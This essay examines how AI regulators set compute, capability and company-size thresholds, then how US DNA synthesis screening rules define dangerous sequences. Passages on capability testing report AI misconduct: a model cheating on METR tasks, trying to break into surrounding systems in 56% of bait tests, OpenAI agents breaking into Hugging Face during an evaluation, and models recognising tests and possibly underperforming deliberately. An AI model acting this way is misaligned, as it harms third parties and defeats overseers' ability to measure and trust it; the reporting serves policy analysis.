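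A developer can train a model with much less compute by distilling it from a larger teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. The ratio may not hold, because DistilBERT was tiny by current standards. Since distillation requires an existing teacher, it can spread a dangerous ability but is unlikely to produce the first model that has it.

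Specialised biological models are a separate problem because they may be worrying at much lower compute from the start. Some predict the shapes of proteins, and others learn from large collections of biological sequences much as a language model learns from text. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the more specialised tools take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Data quality matters more for them, and there is little research on how their abilities scale.

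Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds for general-purpose models, are unsure whether they make sense for these tools. A threshold low enough to cover the tools would apply to a great many laboratories. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one model met the US order's separate biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which lapsed with the order. The EU's threshold is of little use here because it applies to general-purpose models and is a hundred times higher.

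The clearest sign that the link between compute and capability has weakened came from OpenAI's models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reportedly took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although OpenAI has not published either figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues rate GPT-5 in its strongest setting 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. With unchanged methods, a gain of that size would have taken about 28 times as much compute. More generally, Epoch AI reports that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and it thinks better data is the most likely explanation.

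This one case shows that the model with the most compute is not always the most capable, even within a single company. It does not show that compute has stopped mattering, because OpenAI might have built a still better model by applying GPT-5's methods to a larger training run.

### More models above the line, and stronger ones below it

The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold also falls behind the leading models. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler put the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. One developer, Inflection, had officially reported a model above 10^25. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and a second Inflection model above that level, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. A year later, the JRC study's forecasts for the period to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to thousands.

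More models are crossing the threshold partly because compute is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million, and the price of compute halves roughly every two years. The growing count mainly means more work for the regulator. Many of the added models are ordinary by the standards of the day, so the number of dangerous models has not necessarily grown in proportion.

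Capabilities also spread to smaller models. Hyperdimensional notes that 18 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 probably took about thirty times as much, which implies a g of about 10. This estimate is rough, and models that match on benchmarks may still differ in other ways.

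Many of these smaller models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Large open-weight models can catch up even sooner. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to catch up with o1 within months, and with less training compute. In these examples, open-weight models have followed the leading closed ones by between a few months and a year and a half, depending on how small the open model has to be. Once a model is published, a regulator can no longer make the developer withdraw the copies that other people hold.

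A threshold based on cost would make this worse. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in compute, and that sum buys more operations every year. The compute threshold would therefore have risen while better methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability.

### What the filter defence answers

In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, Sara Hooker questioned whether compute indicates risk and warned that the thresholds could soon be obsolete. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned her argument into a short guide for policymakers. Cohere develops language models, and Hooker led its research lab at the time, so the company had a commercial interest in the policy outcome as well as relevant expertise.

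According to the guide, compute determines neither a model's capability nor its risk. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without more compute, and risk depends on where people use the model and what safeguards it has, as well as on its capability. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with medical thresholds for low birth weight, which has a direct and well-documented relation to harm.

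The guide's main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. But this compares parameter counts, not training compute, and a small model trained on a lot of data can take more compute than a larger one. The small models also tend to be newer, so the examples are better evidence that a threshold goes out of date than that compute doesn't predict performance among models of the same age. The guide also claims that no existing model was likely to meet the current thresholds, which was plausible for 10^26 but not for the EU's 10^25.

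Heim and Koessler concede much of the scientific case. They reply that a compute threshold is only an initial filter for choosing which models to test, and isn't meant to measure how dangerous they are. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, also defends filtering by compute before testing. It argues that if regulators relied on capability alone, every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not.

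This addresses the complaint that large models may be harmless. The developer of a harmless model would face some tests and paperwork, and could then argue for lighter treatment. It also addresses the point about context, because Heim and Koessler want separate rules for AI use in areas such as hiring and education, whatever the model's size. The argument about start-ups is persuasive too, since nobody has proposed another measure that is as easy to check before training begins.

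The reply is much weaker against the complaint about small models, because a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets tested, however good the tests are. The European Commission can designate a model below the line, but only if it learns that the model deserves attention. Some developers might also split up or decentralise their training to make its scale harder to see. Transformer thinks this is unlikely for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars, but the developer of a small model already below the line has no need to hide its scale.

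Transformer says its defence of a compute threshold covers only the first appearance of a dangerous capability, not its later spread to smaller models. A threshold suits that purpose well as long as new capabilities appear first in the models with the most compute. The article suggests setting it above GPT-4's compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5. If GPT-5 did take less compute than GPT-4.5, a regulator who followed this advice by projecting the growth of earlier models could have set the threshold too high to catch GPT-5.

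Heim and Koessler respond to the concern that a compute threshold will become obsolete by arguing that officials can update the number, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk should be gradual. In the 2025 JRC study, Heim and his three co-authors wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened, and that they would probably have given different recommendations a year earlier. The weakening took only a year or two, though this does not refute the original defence.

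Updating the threshold also means choosing whether to raise or lower it. To keep tracking the capability that 10^25 FLOP first represented, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 10^24 after two years at g = 3, or to 10^23 at g = 10. The EU already uses 10^23 to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, so at that threshold nearly every general-purpose model would be classed as posing systemic risk. Raising the threshold, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would exclude more and more models with the capabilities that first worried lawmakers.

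Heim and Koessler rightly add that g sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, since society's defences may improve too. But defences don't automatically improve as fast as training does, and they may improve quickly against cyberattacks and slowly against pathogens, so a single threshold for all risks can't match both rates. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and would rely on other regulation once a capability has spread to smaller models.

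## Capability tests and company size as alternatives to compute

Training compute can help a regulator choose which models to examine. A capability threshold depends on the results of that examination. A company or regulator first describes a level of ability it would consider dangerous, and testers then give the model tasks meant to show whether it has that ability. The results are rarely conclusive, so someone has to judge whether the model has reached that level. That judgement determines which safeguards the developer needs before it continues training or releases the model.

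The most detailed examples come from two company policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

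On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

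On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company still described its evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, it assigned the Critical level to a model for the first time.

OpenAI set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and during the test it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full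 control.

OpenAI still had to use judgement in interpreting these striking results, because its definition sets no number for "many" systems and the published examples are one browser and one operating system. It inferred that a model able to do this could also succeed on other systems and without expert guidance. The inference seems reasonable, and OpenAI accepted delays to parts of Astra's development and release because of it.

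OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI requires safeguards against people misusing such a model and against the model taking harmful actions on its own. In tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also screens conversations with separate software and monitors risky accounts more closely, which is meant to catch much of what Astra does not refuse. OpenAI judged that these safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, but initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

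### Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's lower level, CB-1, covers known weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher level, CB-2, covers new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of the world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit.

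Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company based this judgement largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

Much of the evidence is therefore in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used three kinds of automated test for CB-1:

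| Test | Mythos 5.1's result | Result that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | At least 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades synthesis screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | Meets all criteria for all 10 |

Anthropic concluded from the whole set of tests that the model "may" have reached CB-1. It plans to retire the DNA test, because a high score may be only weak evidence that the designs would work biologically.

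For CB-2 the company relied more on experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it 4. Anthropic also found that the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

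Another exercise suggests the opposite. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This comes close to the substitution that CB-2 describes, but the exercise was small, the task was defensive, and the teams only had to produce a plan.

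The decision against CB-2 had less practical effect than it might have, because Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 and the public version of Mythos 5.1 expanded biological safeguards. Organisations can apply to a verification programme if these safeguards hinder their biological research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

### "Cannot rule out" and "cannot be excluded"

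OpenAI's wording resembles the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". Both justify acting before anyone has proved the danger, which makes sense when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

But the IAEA set one value for each material and applies it to every state, so its inspectors only have to establish how much material there is. OpenAI had to investigate a particular model, and its answer changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days. The IAEA can also exclude some cases on physical grounds, since nobody can make a nuclear explosive from one gram of plutonium. A model that fails a test, however, may still have the ability, because the testers may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools. Read literally, "cannot rule out" could therefore apply to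 almost any capable model. Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and neither company's announcement gives a probability.

Anthropic uses two standards of proof. For CB-1, the company finds it difficult to be sure whether the model has the capability, so it treats the model as having it. It reasoned the same way in the 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, so it applied a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. For CB-2, however, its best estimate was that Mythos 5.1 fell short, and it said it held this view "with some uncertainty". If Anthropic had treated uncertainty as it did for CB-1, it might have placed Mythos 5.1 in CB-2.

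A company can defend the looser standard by arguing that a level which applies to every strong model no longer helps to tell them apart. But new weapons could do more harm than known ones, which would normally be a reason to act on weaker evidence. The expanded safeguards partly make up for the looser standard, because Anthropic adopted them without first deciding that the model had reached CB-2.

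### How uncertain the measurements are

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a biology laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that imitated steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety software that would normally block some of their answers.

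Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, so the trial was too small to show much at the rates they found. After the trial, they used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks, and estimated that someone with a language model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

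If a beginner has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task without a model, that estimate implies about a 28% chance with one. The interval runs from 15% to 52%, so the models may have made people slightly less successful or more than doubled their success rate.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a doubling of beginners' success. The mid-2025 models were below that threshold on the trial's best estimate, but a company that counts doubt against the model would have to treat them as above it, because the trial could not rule out a doubling. Anthropic uses one of these standards for CB-1 and the other for CB-2.

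A larger trial would help, but it would be expensive. Researchers would need about 320 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% in completion of the core tasks, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The total of 640 is more than four times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited. Trials are also slow compared with model releases. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February.

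Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools might help more. Their participants also had trouble getting the most from the models, and a trial with beginners can understate what a skilled user could do. In both groups, people named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, but such a test can greatly exaggerate how much a beginner gains in the lab.

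The other kind of uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as success. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, a factor of about 25, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Whether the model crossed a 40-hour threshold, for example, would depend on that scoring choice. By comparison, the European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are off by up to 30%.

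More tests would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about what the result means. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much useful work a model can do, but in a test of whether it can break into computers, the cheating may itself be evidence. OpenAI placed bait around some of its hardest hacking tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

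Even a small technical change to a test can affect which models a threshold covers. When Anthropic updated its virology question test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant and is probably right, but a legal threshold of 0.57 would have covered Opus 5 and not Mythos 5 under the old version, and the reverse under the new one.

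Tests can also become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that this has happened to all of Anthropic's tests of autonomy and that the company is now "going on vibes". Another problem is that models may recognise tests. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5.5 often seems to suspect it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly to stay below a capability threshold. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 doing this.

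### Rules that depend on the developer

Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by basing duties on the company's size. California's SB 53 does this in part by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York's amended RAISE Act also reserves most of its duties for large developers.

Revenue is easy to establish from a company's accounts, and California includes the revenue of affiliates, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting itself into subsidiaries. But California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not count as large, however capable its models were.

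Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a broader version in 2025. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argues for regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than individual models. A law could use a company's yearly spending on AI research and development instead of its revenue, and would then also cover the start-up with no sales.

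Regulating the company rather than the model has an advantage when the danger arises inside the company. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra had to cover training and internal use as well as release. They included limits on network access, monitoring of agents and decisions about which training runs to pause. Such measures apply to a whole organisation and to models it may never sell. A rule for the company could require them without regulators first having to decide whether synthetic data or a teacher model's training counts towards a particular model's compute.

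A company's revenue and spending don't indicate whether any particular model is dangerous. A threshold based on either could cover a large company that makes only harmless models and miss a small one that fine-tunes a published model into something dangerous. Spending thresholds also go out of date, because the same capability costs less each year.

### Timing, independence and ease of checking

Regulators could use any of these measures, but they would get the information at different times and from different people.

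| Measure | When it is available | Who produces the evidence | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The developer | Compare the model's design with chip records |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers | Repeat the tests, ideally without the model's safeguards |
| Revenue or spending | Before training, but based on past accounts | The company and its accountants | Examine the accounts |

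The main weakness of capability tests is that they come late. By the time OpenAI could test Astra's hacking ability, people inside the company were already using it. Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers therefore need some safeguards before they know the test results, and a regulator can use compute or company size to decide where to require them.

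Capability tests are also only partly independent of the developer. METR and a second outside group, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But Anthropic wrote the definition of CB-2, decided whether the model met it, and can change it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic replaced wording about help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with the present wording about replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording is more precise, but it also appears more demanding, and a company that sells the models has an interest in where the threshold is set.

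Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. Repeating them would take suitable experts and access to a version of the model without its safeguards. Some details can't be published because they would help someone make a weapon. An official body with confidential access could check much more, but it would need its own experts and enough time before release.

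These measures work better together than separately. Company size can determine which developers must maintain security and have staff able to run capability tests, compute can give early notice of a large new model, and the tests can determine how strong the model's safeguards should be. This combination would still miss a small developer who uses little compute to build on a published model, since nobody would require that developer to run the tests.

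## How gene synthesis rules decide which DNA sequences are dangerous

A DNA provider can read the exact sequence a customer orders before making it, but it is hard to tell from the sequence whether the molecule could hurt anyone.

Screening rules set the shortest stretch of DNA a provider has to check, called the screening window, and a test for concern, which defines what makes a stretch dangerous. That may be the organism it comes from, what it does in a living cell, or both. US officials have changed both the window and the test since 2010, and they have found it much easier to settle on a length than on a definition of danger.

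### From order to shipment

If a laboratory orders a gene of 1,500 nucleotides and the provider's software uses a 200-nucleotide window, the software in effect checks nucleotides 1 to 200, then 2 to 201, and so on, for a total of 1,301 overlapping stretches. With a 50-nucleotide window, there are 1,451. The window keeps harmless DNA from masking a short dangerous stretch. If the software compared a 3,000-nucleotide order only as a whole, a dangerous stretch of 200 nucleotides would make up less than 7% of it, and the whole order would appear to come from the same source as the harmless DNA.

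The software compares each stretch with databases of known sequences, such as GenBank, a public collection run by the US National Institutes of Health. It also compares the proteins the DNA could encode. Cells read DNA three nucleotides at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid, a building block of proteins. Reading can start at any of three positions on either strand, so each order has six possible translations. A 200-nucleotide window holds 66 complete triplets, and a 50-nucleotide window holds 16.

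In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommends judging the results by a rule called Best Match. For each window, the software finds the database entry that shares the highest percentage of letters with it. If that entry comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin, the order contains a sequence of concern (SOC), unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. A stretch that is 98% identical to a regulated bacterium and 99% identical to a harmless relative is therefore not an SOC.

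Best Match has no minimum similarity, so nobody has to choose a percentage. The US Congress chose one in 2004, when it made it a crime to produce smallpox virus without authorisation and defined the virus using a threshold of 85% of its gene sequence. According to Epstein and colleagues, this definition arguably also covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, and a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law two years later. Some commenters on the 2010 screening guidance wanted providers to investigate every match above a fixed similarity. HHS refused because this would have taken far more expert time and nobody had a criterion that wasn't arbitrary.

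When screening finds a match, a human expert reviews it under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009. The expert then accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it. Vaccine developers and other pathogen researchers regularly order sequences of concern, so the provider mainly needs to know who the customer is. It can check the customer's institution, publications, research plan and biosafety officer. HHS advises providers to refuse the order and contact the FBI if doubts remain.

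*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) finds broad agreement in recent guidance that providers should verify every customer's identity, and also their legitimacy and intended use when the order contains a sequence of concern (SOC). It is less clear how much checking is enough.

Human review is expensive because most matches are likely to be false alarms, even with good software. Suppose 100 of 100,000 orders contain an SOC, and the software flags 95% of those and 2% of the harmless orders. Experts must then review 95 orders that contain an SOC and 1,998 that do not. Companies have told HHS that expert staff account for a growing share of their costs as the price of DNA falls. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed comparing orders automatically with a fixed list, without human analysis, which would have been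 faster and cheaper. Critics considered this less effective than the screening many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months.

### From 200 base pairs to 50 nucleotides

The first US guidance applied to double-stranded DNA, which is measured in base pairs, each made up of one nucleotide from each strand. HHS published a draft in November 2009 that covered orders of at least 200 base pairs. The draft received 22 responses, according to HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). Some respondents thought the 200-base-pair minimum was too short, and others objected that it had no scientific basis.

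HHS agreed that the 200-base-pair figure was arbitrary. In the final version, it told providers to screen double-stranded orders of any length, but it kept 200 base pairs as the length of a sequence of concern that they must be able to find inside a longer order.

The 2010 test for concern was easier to justify. HHS used two lists that already had legal force: the select agents, which nobody in the United States may possess without authorisation, and the Commerce Control List, which restricts exports. Providers did not have to judge for themselves what was dangerous. It would also have been odd to restrict the DNA of an organism that people could buy and ship freely.

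Some commenters wanted a broader definition or a government database of dangerous sequences. HHS replied that it was not yet technically feasible to set objective criteria for sequences from other organisms. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) had similarly found that nobody could build an accurate oversight system by predicting danger from a sequence, although it considered a "yellow flag" system for sequences of concern possible with existing technology.

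In 2020, HHS asked whether to revise the guidance, and most commenters who addressed the window wanted 40 to 50 base pairs. The 2022 draft set the minimum at 50, or 20 for orders of one micromole or more, so the threshold depended on amount as well as length. The final guidance of October 2023 dropped the threshold for amount. It kept the window at 200 nucleotides but recommended reducing it to 50 within three years, and it extended screening to RNA and single-stranded DNA.

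A shorter screening window finds shorter sequences of concern but also allows more accidental matches. If each separate stretch of a harmless order had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a regulated organism by accident, whatever its length, a 1,500-nucleotide gene would have about a 0.7% chance of a false alarm when screened as seven stretches of 200 nucleotides, and about a 3% chance when screened as 30 stretches of 50. The real increase could be larger, because a shorter stretch has fewer nucleotides to distinguish one organism from another.

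The 2023 guidance kept the two lists but added that, as soon as practical, providers should also treat any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity as an SOC, whatever organism it comes from. The evidence could be a published experiment or, if there was none, similarity to a sequence with a verified harmful function. HHS left each organisation to define and document its own criteria.

### The switch to function and the November 2026 policy

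The White House science office's 2024 framework made this advice a funding condition. From April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from providers that declared they followed the framework. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) counts 19 organisations that had publicly made this declaration.

The final framework, from September 2024, also narrowed the older test. Epstein and colleagues describe it as the first US screening policy to cover only those genes from regulated agents that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity, rather than every sequence unique to those agents. The change is smaller according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's summary, which says the Best Match test still applies but providers may exempt sequences that pose no known risk. On that reading, two providers could treat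 the same gene differently and both comply.

A larger change was due on 13 October 2026, when the window would shrink to 50 nucleotides and providers would also have to try to screen for harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. The framework gave three criteria for choosing these sequences: scientific evidence that the sequence contributes to disease or toxicity, how likely people are to recognise it as a candidate for misuse, and how easy it would be to misuse. The last two depend partly on the people who might misuse the sequence, so they may change over time for the same sequence.

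Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the government had still not given providers the guidance on the change that it had promised before the deadline. Sources disagree on whether the framework still applied. An executive order in May 2025 had told agencies to revise or replace it. Epstein and colleagues consider the framework's requirements cancelled from that point, but Ram treated the change as going ahead.

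The replacement, a new national policy, came on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late by NTI's count. It requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a screening system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. NIST will also maintain the list of SOCs and the algorithm for identifying them.

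| US rule | Window | What counts as an SOC | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | 200 base pairs | Best match to a listed agent | Voluntary |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | 200 nucleotides, then 50 within three years | The same, with harmful sequences from any organism to follow | Voluntary |
| White House framework, 2024 | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from 13 October 2026 | Listed agents, with harmless sequences exempt, and harmful sequences from other organisms from the same date | Condition of federal funding, overtaken by the 2025 order |
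| National policy, November 2026 | 50 nucleotides | NIST's list and algorithm | Condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027 |

The choice of NIST may matter more than the shorter window, because a government agency must now decide what individual providers used to decide. NIST will also test screening systems and suppliers by trying to defeat them, instead of relying on the providers' own declarations. NTI reports that an institution that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

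But NIST has these duties only if it receives funding for them, and a later administration can rewrite the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) adds that it is still undetermined how the IGSC will incorporate the policy into its own protocol.

The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but cannot enforce this for customers without federal money. A supplier that serves only such customers can save the cost of screening and, as Gammack complains, may win orders from competitors that screen. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter (reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026).

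Two bills would cover the whole market. Senator Tom Cotton's S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make providers screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Under the bill, as Congress Docket summarizes it, the department would have a year to issue the rules, and providers would check orders against an official list of SOCs. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027, but any of these laws would still need a workable list of SOCs.

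### How often screening systems disagree

Without an official list, the developers of each screening system have had to interpret the rules themselves. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues, 2024) points out that US guidance left most technical decisions open, so screening systems differed widely.

In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) ran about 1.1 million DNA sequences, mostly between 200 and 10,000 base pairs long, through four independently developed screening systems. Each system could flag a sequence, clear it or treat a flag as optional. Some sequences came from pathogens and toxins on government control lists. The rest came from unlisted close relatives of those organisms, from common laboratory organisms such as yeast and fruit flies, and from standard engineered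 parts.

| Outcome | Condition | All sequences | Sequences from controlled agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | At least one system flags it and none clears it, or at least two clear it and none flags it | 80.5% | 52.8% |
| Disputed | At least one system flags it and at least one clears it | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Undecided | No system flags it and at most one clears it | 15.1% | 38.7% |

This definition of agreement is generous, because a sequence counts as agreed even if one system flags it and the other three neither flag nor clear it. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that the systems could also agree and all be wrong.

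The overall agreement rate of 80.5% depends heavily on the mix of sequences. The systems cleared almost all of the uncontrolled sequences but agreed on only about half of those from controlled agents. The published rates imply that about 39% of the collection came from controlled agents, and a larger share would have lowered the overall rate.

This may explain why Beal and Alexanian, who also worked on the larger study, gave different figures in 2025. They reported agreement on 76.4% of sequences and disagreement on 5.1%, while the other 18.5% had been studied too little to classify. Those figures come from unpublished results, also for about 1.1 million sequences, and neither paper explains the difference. If 48% of the earlier collection came from controlled agents instead of 39%, the published rates would give 76.4% agreement and 5.0% disagreement, which nearly matches their figures. Changes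 to the screening systems between the two counts could also explain the difference.

An official test, reported in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025), produced much better results. NIST sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which ones it considered SOCs. Every system identified more than 95% of the SOCs and classified more than 97% of all the sequences as NIST did. But NIST had built the test from current screening recommendations to measure baseline performance, whereas the larger collection includes many genes that scientists barely understand. The two results are compatible if the systems classify the clear cases correctly and differ on the rest.

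The larger study came from the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, in which synthesis companies, software developers, scientists and policymakers are trying to agree on a definition. Its members wrote a rubric for deciding whether to flag a sequence. Any member could propose a change, with scientific references, and the moderators called a vote once no serious technical objections remained. In 11 months, members made 23 proposals, withdrew one and adopted the other 22. Of those adopted, 18 passed unanimously and four each drew one vote against, over details that were easy to settle.

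One rule clears all genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that every living cell uses to make proteins. Members then searched the collection for ribosomal RNA genes filed under other headings and corrected their classification.

The first version of the rubric, completed in September 2025, reduced disputed sequences from controlled viruses by 44.3%. The reduction across the whole collection was only 10.7%, or roughly 5,000 of 48,000 disputed sequences. The consortium had concentrated on viruses that could cause human pandemics. Viral disputes may also be quicker to resolve, because they are mostly about whether a relative of a controlled virus is dangerous too, and one decision can settle many sequences. The systems' disagreements about bacteria are mostly over individual genes.

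These reductions are based on how many sequences the members reclassified, not on a rerun of the four systems to see whether they now agree. The developers have since updated their systems to follow the rubric, so the systems should agree more in future, though partly because they all follow the same rules. The undecided group, which was more than three times as large as the disputed one, shrank by only 0.3%.

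### Penalties without a standard

A provider that is too cautious about a disputed sequence loses money because the customer can go elsewhere. If it is too permissive, the government may later disagree with its decision and punish it. Beal and Alexanian argue that these risks give even responsible companies a reason to oppose strict enforcement as long as there is no standard for which orders they can safely fill.

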